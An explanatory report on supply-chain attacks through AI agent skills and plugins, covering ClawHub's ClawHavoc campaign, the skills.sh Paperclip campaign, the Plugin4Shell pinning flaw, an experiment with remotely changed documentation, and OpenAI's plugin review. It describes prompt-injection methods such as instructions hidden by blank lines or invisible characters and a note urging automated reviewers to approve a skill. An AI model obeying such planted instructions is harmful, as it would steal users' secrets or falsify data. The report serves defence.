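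A skill's author can list the tools it needs, but the standard does not require agents to enforce the list. According to Li and colleagues, Claude Code considers the list when authorising tool use, while Anthropic's software kit for building agents ignores it. The same skill runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's API but with the user's full permissions in Claude Code, unless the user turns on isolation modes there.

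A skill that can write files can also edit the standing instructions that many agents read at the start of each session. The agent may then follow the added text in sessions that do not use the skill.

### OpenClaw and the ClawHavoc campaign

OpenClaw, formerly called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, is an AI assistant that people run on their own computers. Many connect it to their email, WhatsApp, calendars and notes, so a malicious skill can reach all of these. The Hacker News reported that in early 2026 the only requirement for publishing on OpenClaw's marketplace, ClawHub, was a GitHub account at least a week old. Snyk, which sells security tools, says that ClawHub required no security review or code signing and that skills did not run in a sandbox by default.

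Around the start of February, Oren Yomtov of Koi, another security vendor, used an OpenClaw agent to help audit all 2,857 skills on ClawHub. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) reports 341 malicious skills and attributes 335 to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc.

The attackers chose names that people were likely to search for. They presented 111 skills as cryptocurrency tools and 57 as YouTube utilities, and gave 29 others names resembling ClawHub's own. The documentation looked professional, but the helper program it listed as a prerequisite was malware. On Macs it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It collects saved passwords, browser data, Telegram chats, documents and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The Windows program recorded keystrokes and could capture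 passwords and API keys.

ClawHavoc could succeed if a person simply followed the installation steps, without exploiting a flaw in OpenClaw or manipulating the model. A sandbox around the agent would not have protected someone who ran the helper program outside it.

The other six skills used different methods. Two contained working code for searching a prediction market, but an ordinary search also opened a backdoor, so a reviewer who checked only the installation steps would have missed the backdoor. Another, presented as a weather tool, sent the secrets in OpenClaw's configuration file to an outside address.

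### Why the counts differ

The 341 malicious skills Koi found made up 11.9% of ClawHub at the time. By 16 February, Koi had found 824, and the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills. Li and colleagues give a higher figure for that month's campaign, at least 1,184. The Chinese security company Antiy attributed those skills to twelve accounts. Its count may be higher because it covered a longer period or included skills that ClawHub had already removed.

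The number of accounts is informative because one attacker can upload the same skill many times. Koi's list has more than 20 versions of a "wallet tracker" whose names differ only in a few random characters. A count of malicious skills therefore reflects how often attackers uploaded them, and is weak evidence of how many attackers there were or how many people they reached.

*ClawdPwned*, a workshop paper from the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, classified only 49 of 2,556 ClawHub skills (1.9%) as likely malicious. Koi's catalogue was only slightly larger, so size can't explain why its count was seven times as high. Timing might explain the difference if the researchers collected their skills before most of the ClawHavoc uploads or after ClawHub had removed many of them.

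Koi looked for malware and theft, while *ClawdPwned* used the OWASP LLM Top 10, a general list of security risks in applications built on language models. The 49 skills in *ClawdPwned* include one that collects full credit card details and makes purchases autonomously, and another that manipulates Reddit votes through several accounts. The Reddit skill may do exactly what its user wants, which makes it misuse rather than an attack on the user.

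Other early figures are just as far apart. A study by Snyk staff (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026, *Technical Report*) confirmed 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills from several marketplaces. The security vendor Bitdefender found that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the first few weeks carried malicious payloads, according to Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, also a security vendor.

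#### Risky patterns and confirmed malice

In December 2025, Liu, Wang and colleagues collected 42,447 skills from two other marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. They removed duplicates, very short skills and those not in English, then scanned the remaining 31,132 for 14 patterns. They found at least one pattern in 8,126 skills, or 26.1% of those scanned.

The researchers call these patterns vulnerabilities, but warn that the word covers deliberate malice, careless code, and practices that could unintentionally enable harm, and that their scanner cannot reliably tell these apart. Failing to specify an exact version of a software library counts, for example. So do many normal functions of security tools, which is why 67.4% of skills in that category were flagged. Only 5.2% of all skills had a pattern that the researchers considered a strong sign of malicious intent.

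The scanner had a precision of 86.7% (the share of its detections that were correct) and a recall of 82.5% (the share of real cases it found) on a sample of 200 hand-labelled skills. If those rates held for the whole collection, the true figure would be 8,126 × 0.867 ÷ 0.825, or about 8,540 skills (27.4%). False detections and missed cases nearly cancel out, so the main reason for caution is the broad definition.

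Several of the same researchers then ran suspicious skills to see what they did. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills from the same two marketplaces in January 2026 and scanned them for suspicious code and instructions, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate several times in an isolated container with fake passwords and keys, and watched for attempts to send these out or to contact undocumented addresses. Two researchers then reviewed the remaining 762 skills by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection.

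One attacker who impersonated known brands produced 54.1% of the 157 confirmed malicious skills. Most of the 157 either used code to steal passwords and keys or used written instructions to take control of the agent, and few did both. The marketplaces removed all of the skills after the researchers reported them.

The 0.16% figure is probably too low, because the researchers did not run the 94,093 skills that passed the first scan, and a skill could escape detection by waiting longer than the 60-second limit. Even so, it is a much better estimate of the share of malicious skills on those two marketplaces than 26.1%.

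Counts of malicious skills can also be misleading when the number of skills scanned is growing. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the number of skills the antivirus company ESET blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000 in the first half of 2026. But Paubox's *Researchers find thousands of malicious AI skills as technique spreads* reports that the number ESET scanned grew from 60,000 to nearly 900,000 over the same months. The share blocked as malicious therefore fell from about 1% to 0.3%.

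The largest count is from VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, which also sells security products. Its *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) covers 35,878 skills submitted to the service, of which VirusTotal judged 6,637 (18.5%) malicious. That share does not show how common malicious skills are on any marketplace, because people may be more likely to submit skills they distrust.

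| Source | Where and when | Skills examined | Skills counted | Share | What was counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | Two marketplaces, December 2025 | 31,132 | 8,126 | 26.1% | At least one risky pattern |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | The same two, January 2026 | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% | Malice confirmed by running the skill |
| Koi | ClawHub, around 1 February 2026 | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% | Malware or theft |
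| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Several marketplaces, by 5 February 2026 | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% | Confirmed malicious payloads |
| *ClawdPwned* | ClawHub, 2026 | 2,556 | 49 | 1.9% | Likely malicious, using a general list of risks |
| ESET, in Palmer | Public repositories, first half of 2026 | About 900,000 | Over 3,000 | 0.3% | Blocked as malicious |
| VirusTotal | Skills submitted to it, by October 2026 | 35,878 | 6,637 | 18.5% | Judged malicious |

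### Attacks without malicious code

In VirusTotal's analysis, 62% of the malicious skills contained no malicious code, only plain-language instructions for the agent to carry out. One skill for looking up World Health Organization data contained an instruction to report zero malaria cases in Nigeria, whatever the real figure. Antivirus software built to recognise harmful programs would have little to detect in this skill, because it would not steal or install anything.

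Most of these instructions are visible to anyone who reads the files, although some look routine. In 90 skills (1.4% of the malicious ones), the author hid them from human readers, using hundreds of blank lines in 56 skills, comments that web pages do not display in 28, and invisible characters in six. VirusTotal recommends reviewing the raw file instead of the formatted page, and removing invisible characters before scanning.

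Having a language model read skills helps against attacks of this kind, but the model may itself be vulnerable to prompt injection. One skill in VirusTotal's collection was presented as a way to check an agent's memory for hidden text, but its own hidden text told the agent to save a new instruction in that memory. It ended with a note to automated reviewers that called the skill safe and asked them to approve it.

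### ClawHub's response

After Koi's audit, OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, added a way for signed-in users to report skills. According to The Hacker News, ClawHub automatically hides a skill once more than three users have reported it. User reports are unlikely to catch a well-made password stealer quickly, since its victims may not notice anything wrong.

OpenClaw also arranged for VirusTotal to scan the skills on ClawHub. VirusTotal (2026) said that month that it used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to read each skill's instructions and scripts and summarise what the skill actually does. According to the security vendor Penligent, ClawHub approves skills that VirusTotal considers benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones, blocks malicious ones and repeats the scans daily. OpenClaw warns that a skill with a clean result may still contain harmful instructions.

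There is little evidence of how well this has worked. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a malicious skill that disappeared from ClawHub on 3 February, while a variant with almost the same name stayed up and gained nearly 100 installations. Two days later, at least eight skills that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues had confirmed as malicious were still on ClawHub. These cases date from the first days of the response, but Fadilpašić's *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (2026) reported new malicious skills in June, including two that stole data from Macs.

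NorthEcho, which was promoting its own scanner, tested 12 malicious skills. ClawHub's moderation flagged nine, and VirusTotal flagged none. The test is far too small to give a reliable rate, and it seems to have covered only VirusTotal's search for known malware, not its language-model analysis. One of the three skills that ClawHub missed was the most installed of those still online, though it had only 39 installations.

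Malicious skills have continued to reach ClawHub, but these reports don't show how many the scans have stopped. A fair test would compare the share of new uploads that turn out to be malicious before and after scanning began, using the same criteria for both periods.

Scanning has other known weaknesses. In *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits reports finding several ways around a Cisco skill scanner. The firm then submitted changes to strengthen the scanner.

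### The July 2026 campaign on skills.sh

In July 2026, an attacker used skills.sh, a registry run by the cloud company Vercel, to spread copies of skills for Paperclip, a popular AI tool. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the campaign. Zenity sells security products, but it published detailed evidence, and Vercel and GitHub acted on it.

On 2 July, the attacker set up a GitHub organisation with a name very close to Paperclip's and copied the genuine project into it. The skills appeared on skills.sh by 5 July and were still harmless, so they could gain installations and a reputation before the attacker added malicious instructions on 11 July. That day they reached eighth place on the site's list of trending skills.

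The main skill files still described legitimate tasks. The attacker had put the harmful command in a separate setup guide, which an agent would open only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. Someone who read only the main files would have missed it. The command downloaded a program that searched more than 100 locations for login keys, cloud passwords and other secrets, and sent what it found to the attacker.

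By 2 August, the skills had more than 1.7 million installations in total, but Zenity does not know how many people lost data. The registry counts installations of each skill separately and does not count unique users. Several of the skills showed close to 300,000 installations each, which suggests that many people installed the whole set at once. Some installed the skills while they were still harmless, and others may never have triggered the setup guide.

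The same attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI, the Python package registry. Researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, but the skills remained malicious and publicly listed for about three weeks. Over the years, PyPI has attracted people who look for malware there, and the skills registries need the same kind of attention.

An account-age rule like ClawHub's would probably have made little difference, because the attacker waited nine days after setting up the fake organisation before making the skills harmful, and could have waited longer.

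### Why removing a listing does not recall a skill

Vercel and GitHub removed the listings and repositories within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity. This stopped new installations from those pages but did not affect copies people had already installed. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that users have to remove those copies themselves.

Installing a skill copies its folder to the user's computer, and the agent reads that copy each time it starts. The agent doesn't need to contact the marketplace again, so the skill can keep working after its listing is removed. The user's original approval also remains in force. ChatGPT's 2023 plugins were much easier to withdraw because every request passed through ChatGPT, so OpenAI could stop sending requests to a plugin.

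Deleting a malicious skill's folder may not be enough. The skill may have added instructions to the agent's memory, and the attacker can keep using stolen passwords until someone changes them. Zenity therefore advises users to treat the whole computer as compromised if the malicious program ran, and to replace every password and key the program could have reached.

Copies of a malicious skill also spread beyond the people who installed it. In November 2026, the security company AIR Security reported that an attacker had been publishing supposedly improved versions of popular programming skills since July, and that these versions installed a Windows trojan. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that the original account was gone, but AIR still found the malware in 487 public repositories on 26 November. Of these, 413 were forks, copies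 that GitHub users can make with a click. Another 20 were real developers' repositories to which the attacker had added the malware with a stolen access token. One malicious skill was still listed on skills.sh as having passed three separate security scans.

Agents could partly reduce the risk by checking their installed skills against a list of known malicious ones. Koi offers a free skill that does this for OpenClaw, but it protects only people who install it and finds only skills that Koi has already identified. Agent developers could build such a check into their products and run it at every start-up. They would need to compare the skills' files, not just their names, because attackers can easily upload the same skill under a new name.

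## Extensions that changed after they were approved

Reviewers approve one version of an extension, but the agent may load a different version days or months later. In the skills.sh campaign of July 2026, the attacker added the harmful instructions at least six days after the skills appeared. Better review before approval can only catch malware that is already present.

An extension's package, its dependencies and the outside content it relies on can all change after it is approved. The package is the extension's own files. The dependencies are the libraries and programs by other authors that those files need to run. The outside content is any web page or server response that the agent consults while following the extension's instructions.

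A review covers at most an extension's package, its dependencies and the outside web content it uses, as they were at the time of the review. The user later runs all three as they are at that time. The approval still applies only if none of them has changed, or if someone has checked the differences. In practice a review often covers less, because the reviewer reads the package and trusts the other two without checking them.

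### The package: Plugin4Shell

Marketplaces for programming agents commonly guard against later changes to a plugin by pinning it to the version they reviewed. Most plugins are stored with Git, a program that records successive versions of code and gives each saved version, or commit, a 40-character hash computed from its contents. Altered code therefore has a different hash. The marketplace records the hash of the version it reviewed, and the agent is supposed to install only that version. Anthropic pins every plugin in its community marketplace this way after an automated screening.

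In September 2026, AIR Security disclosed a flaw in this arrangement and named it Plugin4Shell. According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, four programming agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI) requested the approved version of a plugin but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make Git supply different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the approved version.

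The agents did not check whether the version they fetched matched the pin. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the fix as a single line of code that identifies the fetched version and stops the installation if the two differ. Applications that install one type of package listed in the MCP Registry already make a similar comparison. A marketplace could not do this check for the agents, because each agent fetches the code on the user's own machine.

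Users had good reason to think pinning protected them. According to Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), GitHub's own documentation said that later changes to the repository would not affect a pinned installation.

#### Who was exposed

An attacker first needed control of the plugin's repository. This could happen if the author turned malicious, someone stole the author's account, or the repository passed to a new owner. AIR reports that 925 skills already in use were hijacked through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. These are AIR's own figures, but if they are even roughly right, gaining control of a repository is not very hard.

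Sakis (2026) points out in *Plugin4Shell* that the main version of the attack worked only for plugins stored outside GitHub, because GitHub's website blocks the kind of label that version relied on. Many plugins are on GitHub, but the agents do not require this. Anthropic lets marketplace owners list plugins from a Git repository on any host, and GitHub lets Copilot's command-line version install from any Git address. AIR adds that GitHub's rule does not stop the variant that affected Gemini CLI.

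AIR calls the flaw "zero-click", meaning the victim does not have to do anything. In its scenario, a marketplace reviews and pins a harmless plugin, and people install it. The author issues a harmless update, which the marketplace also pins. The attacker then substitutes other code, and the agent installs it during the next automatic update.

This depends on automatic updates being on. In Claude Code, they are on by default for official marketplaces and off for third-party ones, according to Rubinlake's *Claude Code Plugin Marketplace Trial*, a consultancy's assessment that cites Anthropic's documentation. Sakis reports AIR as saying that Claude Code and Codex update plugins by default, which is only partly true for Claude Code. A user who had left automatic updates off would still have been vulnerable when updating the plugin manually.

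#### The vendors' responses

AIR found the flaw in May 2026 and told all four vendors in June. The table shows the position in late September.

| Agent | Fixed version | What the vendor made public |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179, released on 16 June | Release notes that do not mention the fix |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | One line in the list of changes |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | A statement that GitHub blocks the labels involved |
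| Gemini CLI | None planned | A move of most users to its successor, Antigravity |

None of the vendors had published a security advisory by 18 September, and the flaw had no CVE number, the identifier that security teams use to track known flaws. Digital Matters searched later that month and found no advisory or CVE number. A company that decides when to update by reading release notes would have had no reason to update Claude Code quickly. However, Claude Code and Codex normally update automatically, and Claude Code had reached version 2.1.278 by 21 September.

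AIR sells protection against malicious extensions, and its post says that customers of its products were unaffected. OpenAI's changelog for Codex also supports AIR's account of the flaw, because it describes the check that AIR had found missing. For Claude Code, the fixed version number comes from AIR, which says that Anthropic confirmed the fix on 17 June.

AIR's claims about the flaw's importance deserve more caution. The "millions of agents" in its headline counts agents that had the flaw, and Sakis, citing The Register, knew of no attack. Criminals had already been exploiting weak controls on skill marketplaces for more than seven months when AIR called Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, so that claim is true only on a narrow definition.

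### Dependencies: the same name, different code

Suppose a skill for making charts contains a script that needs a public drawing library. If the script specifies "version 2.0 or later", the software that installs libraries will usually fetch the newest version available. A reviewer may have tested the skill with version 2.3, while a user who installs it a month later gets version 2.4. The skill itself has not changed, so its hash still matches the approved one, and even a correct check of the pin would not detect the new library.

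Libraries have dependencies too, so a reviewer who wanted to know exactly what would run would have to list every library that the skill brings in, directly or indirectly, with its version. Unspecified library versions are one of the risky patterns that Liu, Wang and colleagues counted. Developers usually leave the version out because of haste or for convenience, and the omission becomes dangerous only if someone publishes a bad version.

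Red Hat (2026), in guidance on Claude Code plugins, gives a related example from the automated jobs that developers use to test and publish code. These jobs often borrow steps from another project. If a job refers to that project's main branch instead of a fixed version, each run executes whatever the branch contains at that moment.

In September 2026, Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, reported a case that shows how a trusted package can become malicious. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes how an attacker hijacked a programming assistant's session at a software company, and the assistant recommended a poisoned package from PyPI. After stealing access tokens, the attacker released a worm that spread to about 100 of the company's internal repositories. The worm also poisoned a package published under the company's name, which led to a second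 infection.

The second infection in this incident followed the same pattern, in which users trusted the company's package by name, the code changed, and nothing compared the new code with a version someone had examined. But the incident did not begin with an approved extension, so it is not evidence of how often this happens to skills.

### Outside content: AIR's experiment

An extension that gets its instructions from a web page can start behaving differently without anything changing on the user's computer. AIR tested this in June 2026 with a skill that offered to build a company's landing page (the first page visitors to its website see) after a short interview about its brand. The skill used Google Stitch, a real design tool. It told the agent to consult the tool's online documentation, treat it as authoritative and handle any installation without bothering the user.

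AIR, not Google, owned the documentation's address. The page at that address was harmless while marketplaces and scanners were assessing the skill. AIR changed the page afterwards, and agents that used the skill followed the new instructions. The reviewers had trusted a page they did not control, and no one checked it again when an agent read it.

Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, argues that reading the skill's instructions carefully would hardly have helped, because an honest author might have written each of them. It is sensible to send an agent to current documentation when a tool is new and changing quickly, and to spare the user the details of installation. A reviewer had to know where Google keeps its documentation to notice anything wrong.

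#### What others confirmed

Hoppe examined the experiment's traces on GitHub, including the proposal to add the skill to a public collection, the review of that proposal and the file itself. The file contained no malicious code, and it was still in the collection on 23 September, three months after AIR explained its purpose. This supports AIR's account of how the skill got past reviewers.

The number of people the skill reached is much less certain. AIR says that it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts, and that every scanner AIR tried, including those of Cisco and NVIDIA, marked it as safe. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, attributes the 26,000 figure to AIR. AIR also promoted the skill with an Instagram advertisement, so even an accurate count would not show how far a skill spreads through a marketplace alone.

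The changed instructions only collected the user's email address, which is milder than AIR's claim, in its later post about Plugin4Shell, to have "seized control" of these agents. An attacker could have asked for more, and the skill's instructions had already prepared the agent to install software. If AIR's count is right, the experiment shows that an attack on that scale was possible, but not how much damage it would do. AIR accepted some of the risk to real users that Iqbal and colleagues had avoided in 2023, and learned something about reviews that a study of published files could not have shown.

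#### A link is an exposure

A skill that refers to an outside page may be harmless. Programming skills often need current documentation, and the page's owner may never misuse it. But whoever controls the page can influence the agent later. For an attack to succeed, someone must use that influence, and the agent must follow the new text and have the permissions to do harm. A scan that counts references measures how many skills depend on the good behavior of whoever controls the outside pages, which helps in deciding which skills to examine first.

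The risk also depends on how the skill has the agent use the page. If the agent only reads the current exchange rate from it, the page's owner can supply a wrong number or attempt prompt injection. The owner can do much more, without needing prompt injection, if the skill has the agent follow the page as installation instructions.

MCP servers have the same weakness. Red Hat notes that the operator of an MCP server can change what the server returns without altering the plugin that connects to it, so the change triggers neither a review nor an automated test. A fixed server address in the plugin ensures only that the agent contacts the same address each time.

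### What each remedy fixes and costs

No single remedy covers all three kinds of change, and some only limit the damage.

| Remedy | Changed package | Changed dependency | Changed outside content | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed version with a verified hash | Prevents it | Only if the package includes a copy | No effect | Reviewing every update |
| Locked dependencies | No effect | Prevents it | No effect | Keeping the list current |
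| Repeated scans | May detect it | May detect it | May detect it if the scanner follows links | Computing and false alarms |
| Renewed consent | Gives the user a choice | Only if the agent tracks dependencies | Rarely practical | Interruptions |
| Limits on network access | Limits the damage | Can block downloads | Blocks unapproved sites | Maintaining a list of sites |

#### Fixed versions with verified hashes

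Checking a package against its pin is the best remedy for a changed package, and the check takes almost no resources to run once a developer has added it to the agent. Trent recommends turning off automatic updates for any agent that does not yet verify its pins, though this also delays useful fixes.

A version number identifies a plugin's code less reliably than a hash does, because the author chooses the number and can give the same one to two different sets of files. Anthropic lets plugin authors set a version number, and existing users then receive an update only when that number changes. If the author omits it, Claude Code uses the commit's hash instead.

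Some plugins have no fixed version to verify. Claude Code can obtain a plugin by running a command on the user's machine, and that command may produce different files each time. For its approvals to last, a marketplace would have to exclude such plugins or ask their developers to publish the finished files.

Pinning plugins to approved versions creates continuing review work. A marketplace with 1,000 plugins, each updated once a month, would have about 33 updates to assess every day. If it assesses them slowly, users keep running old versions with known flaws. If it approves them automatically, the pin guarantees that users get the version the author submitted, but provides little evidence that the version is safe.

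#### Locked dependencies

An author can use a lock file to list the exact version and hash of every library an extension needs, including the libraries those libraries need. If the installer enforces the list, the chart-making skill will always use version 2.3 of its drawing library. The marketplace should check that the lock file is complete and is part of the pinned package, or an attacker could change the list too.

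If someone finds a serious flaw in a locked version, users remain exposed until the extension's author updates the list of locked versions and the marketplace approves the new package. Abandoned extensions, such as the unmaintained MCP servers that programming agents still install, never get that update. Locking is still worth the work for actively maintained extensions, because software can automatically alert authors to known flaws, while nobody can inspect a version before it exists.

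Organizations can also keep their own approved copies of libraries. Trent suggests sending all package installations through an internal server or an approved list, which would apply even when an agent installs a package that isn't in any lock file. This would have helped guard against AIR's skill, which contained instructions for agents to install the newest version of a tool.

#### Repeated scans

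Rescanning an extension can reveal changes made after its first review. ClawHub rescans its skills daily, and OpenAI does the same for its 2026 plugin directory. A change made at a random time between daily scans goes unexamined for 12 hours on average. By comparison, the skills in the skills.sh campaign remained malicious and listed for three weeks.

A shorter delay helps only if the scanner examines the changed content and recognizes it as harmful. A scanner that reads only the package will find AIR's skill unchanged every day. One that follows links can examine the outside page, but the page's owner may serve harmless text to the scanner and something else to agents. Scanning more often does not solve this, and it creates more false alarms to investigate. Repeated scans are still a useful supplement to pinning, especially for finding malware that the first scan missed.

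#### Renewed consent

Skills usually keep their original approval when their files change. An agent could instead record a hash of the approved files, check the current files against it at each start, and ask the user to approve the skill again if they differ. This check takes little computation and would catch edits made on the user's own machine, which a marketplace cannot detect.

Asking users to approve changes to an extension is a weak safeguard, because Claude Code's users approve the great majority of its permission requests and few people could judge a list of altered files in a skill that someone else wrote. Asking about every corrected spelling mistake would make this worse. Agents could ask only when an update adds something the user can understand, such as access to email or a new website. This would require authors to declare what their extensions use and agents to enforce those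 declarations, which the skills standard does not require.

Outside pages change too often for this to work. The text, advertisements or date on a documentation site may change several times a day, and the user could not tell an ordinary edit from an attack.

#### Limits on run-time network access

The most direct protection against changed web content is to prevent the agent from reading pages nobody has approved. If an administrator had permitted only Google's real documentation site, the agent could not have opened AIR's imitation. The administrator would have to choose the addresses independently, because copying them from the skill would have put AIR's address on the approved list.

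Network limits can also reduce the damage from a bad package or library, because stolen passwords are of little use to an attacker if the program cannot send them anywhere. The limits have to hold when something goes wrong. In version 0.147.0 of Codex, OpenAI made the agent deny network access when a policy update fails, which is safer, though it may interrupt work.

Whoever maintains the list of approved sites has to keep it up to date, and the amount of work depends on the agent. An agent that formats documents may need no network access, while one that researches unfamiliar software may need a new site every few minutes. An approved site can also change or be taken over by an attacker, so the list leaves the user with fewer page owners to trust, but the user still has to trust those owners.

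Authors can avoid some of these connections by copying the necessary documentation into the package. The outside content then becomes part of P, which reviewers can read and the marketplace can pin. However, someone has to replace the copy when the tool changes. That may mean one update a year for a mature tool, but an old copy could soon stop working for a new one, like the design tool in AIR's experiment.

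## How OpenAI's 2026 plugin directory reviews extensions

OpenAI's plugin directory, which serves both ChatGPT and Codex, has much stricter requirements than ClawHub, where anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish a skill in early 2026. Authors must verify their identity, and their plugins must pass automated scans. If a plugin connects to a server, its author must also prove that they control the server's domain, and a review team tests the plugin before the public can install it. After publication, however, changes to the server can reach users without anyone at OpenAI reviewing them.

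### One format for apps, skills and servers

The directory grew out of two products. In December 2025 OpenAI opened a directory of apps, which connected ChatGPT to outside services through MCP, according to the software vendor Alpic. OpenAI added plugins to Codex in March 2026. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI introduces plugins for its Codex programming assistant* (2026) reports that these could include skills and connections to other applications. On 9 July OpenAI moved the app directory into the plugin directory, according to its help page *Kontrol Admin, Keamanan, dan Kepatuhan dalam aplikasi (Enterprise, Edu, dan Business)*.

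In the merged format, an app connects to a service and a skill supplies the instructions for a task. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* gives the example of a plugin that gathers progress reports from Slack and the project tracker Linear, then drafts a weekly update from a template. The plugin's author packs a manifest, a folder of skills and a short file containing the MCP server's address into one ZIP file. OpenAI accepts either its own Codex layout or Agent Plugins, which 9to5Mac describes as an open, vendor-neutral standard.

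The ZIP file contains the skills themselves, so OpenAI can read every line of them. It contains only the address of the server, whose code stays with the author.

### A calendar plugin goes through review

Suppose a company called Larkspur runs an online calendar and wants to offer it as a plugin. Under OpenAI's published procedure for authors, Larkspur first verifies its business, and the directory will show that verified name beside the plugin. Larkspur then uploads the ZIP file.

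Next, Larkspur proves that it controls the server's domain. OpenAI issues a unique string of characters, and Larkspur must publish exactly that string at a fixed address on the domain. An impostor who copied Larkspur's logo could not do this without access to Larkspur's website.

Automated scans check the listing text, the skills and the server's tools. Some findings block the submission until Larkspur fixes them, and others go to the review team for a decision. OpenAI also refuses packages that contain lifecycle hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points in an agent's work. Developers who need hooks can still distribute the plugin outside the directory, and people can install it manually in Codex.

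A plugin with an MCP connection needs five positive test cases, in which it should act, and three negative ones, in which it should not. A positive case for Larkspur might be the question "When am I free on Thursday afternoon?", together with the tool the model should call and the answer it should give. In a negative case, a user might ask Larkspur to pay a dentist's bill, which it should decline because it has no payment function. Larkspur also supplies a video demonstration and a test account with sample data. Reviewers must be able to log in to the account without a code sent by text message.

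The review team emails its decision. Larkspur can appeal a rejection by replying to the email, or correct the package and resubmit it. Once OpenAI approves the plugin, Larkspur chooses when to publish it.

Test cases are a clear improvement on the 2023 review because they show whether the plugin works. But Larkspur writes all eight, so they cover only the situations it chose. Plugins that contain only skills need neither test cases nor a video.

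### What happens when the plugin changes

If Larkspur edits a skill or the listing text, it must upload a new ZIP file, which goes through its own checks and review. Changes to the server need no new submission. OpenAI scans the server daily, and updated tools go live once they pass the automated checks.

Suppose Larkspur corrects a spelling mistake in one tool's description and adds a second tool for sharing calendars, whose description includes an instruction to use it for every question about time. The scan would probably flag that instruction, and OpenAI would hold back the new tool but let the correction through. Larkspur can see the held text beside the live version, rewrite the held text and request another scan.

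Larkspur can instead appeal to the review team, which considers all the held tool changes from that scan together. Automatic updates to the server's tools stop during the appeal, so fixing a valid finding is usually quicker. These appeals do not cover changes to the package, the sign-in method or server-wide instructions.

When OpenAI holds a change to an existing tool, ChatGPT keeps using the description OpenAI approved earlier. The 2023 plugins had no such protection. The hold does not cover the server's code, so if Larkspur changes how its server handles tool calls, the change takes effect as soon as Larkspur installs it.

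### Three labels that grant no permission

Every tool in the directory must carry three labels, each set to true or false. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* defines them as follows:

- **Read-only** is true if the tool only retrieves, calculates or previews something. Finding a free hour in a calendar is read-only. Adding a meeting is not.
- **Destructive** is true if the tool might delete, overwrite or cancel something, or do anything else that is hard to reverse. Deleting a meeting is destructive, even if the calendar has an undo button.
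- **Open-world** is true if the tool deals with public or open-ended destinations. Searching the web for concerts is open-world, although it changes nothing. A tool that stays inside one private calendar is not, even if that calendar is on a remote server.

Larkspur's tools would then have these labels:

| Fictional tool | Read-only | Destructive | Open-world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a free hour | True | False | False |
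| Add a private appointment | False | False | False |
| Delete a meeting | False | True | False |
| Search for public concerts | True | False | True |
| Email an invitation to any address | False | True | True |

The invitation counts as destructive because nobody can unsend an email.

OpenAI says of these labels, "Annotations inform client safeguards; they do not grant permission". They also do not replace sign-in, checks on what an account may do, or a person's confirmation before an irreversible step. A correct label on Larkspur's deletion tool can prompt ChatGPT to ask before using it, but Larkspur's server must still check that the person asking is allowed to delete that meeting.

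Anthropic explains that Claude can run read-only tools without asking each time, so a deletion tool falsely labelled read-only might run unnoticed. OpenAI no longer requires developers to justify their labels in writing, so catching such a tool depends on the automated review and the tests.

### Rules on data, hidden effects and rivals

OpenAI's guidelines require each tool to request only the information it needs. Larkspur may ask for a date and a meeting length, but not for the user's exact location or the whole conversation "just in case". Its answers should contain only what the user needs, without internal tracking numbers. The guidelines also bar plugins from handling payment card data, protected health information, government identity numbers or passwords.

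Iqbal and colleagues found requests for passwords among the 2023 plugins, as well as a plugin that received health details it did not need. A narrow input form makes such oversharing less likely because it can restrict a field to a date, for example, but a free-text "notes" field would still accept a medical history.

Tools must not have hidden side effects, and their descriptions must match what they do. OpenAI also requires a separate tool for each operation. Larkspur could not offer one general tool that looks up further commands on its server and runs them, because reviewers would never see those commands.

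Developers may not write descriptions that steer the model towards their own plugin or away from a rival's. OpenAI also lists "best" and "official" among the words to avoid in a tool's name. Expedia's 2023 description would break the rule on descriptions today because it included an instruction to use Expedia for any travel question.

OpenAI seems to make exceptions to some of its rules. The guidelines prohibit plugins that carry out investment trades or cryptocurrency transfers, yet OpenAI's help page on plugins explains what to do if a trade through the Coinbase plugin is still pending. An Epic plugin gives approved hospital staff access to patient charts, despite the ban on health information. Both companies may have agreed special terms with OpenAI, but outside authors cannot learn those terms from the guidelines.

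### Which known failures would the review catch?

The table applies OpenAI's procedure to failures from 2023 to 2026. The judgements are inferences from the published rules, not test results.

| Known failure | Step most likely to catch it | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Expedia's claim on all travel questions | Scan of the description | Subtler wording that the model happens to favour |
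| ChatSSHPlug's request for passwords | Scan of the tool's inputs | A general text field into which users paste passwords |
| A poisoned MCP tool description | Scan of the description | The same instruction in the tool's results |
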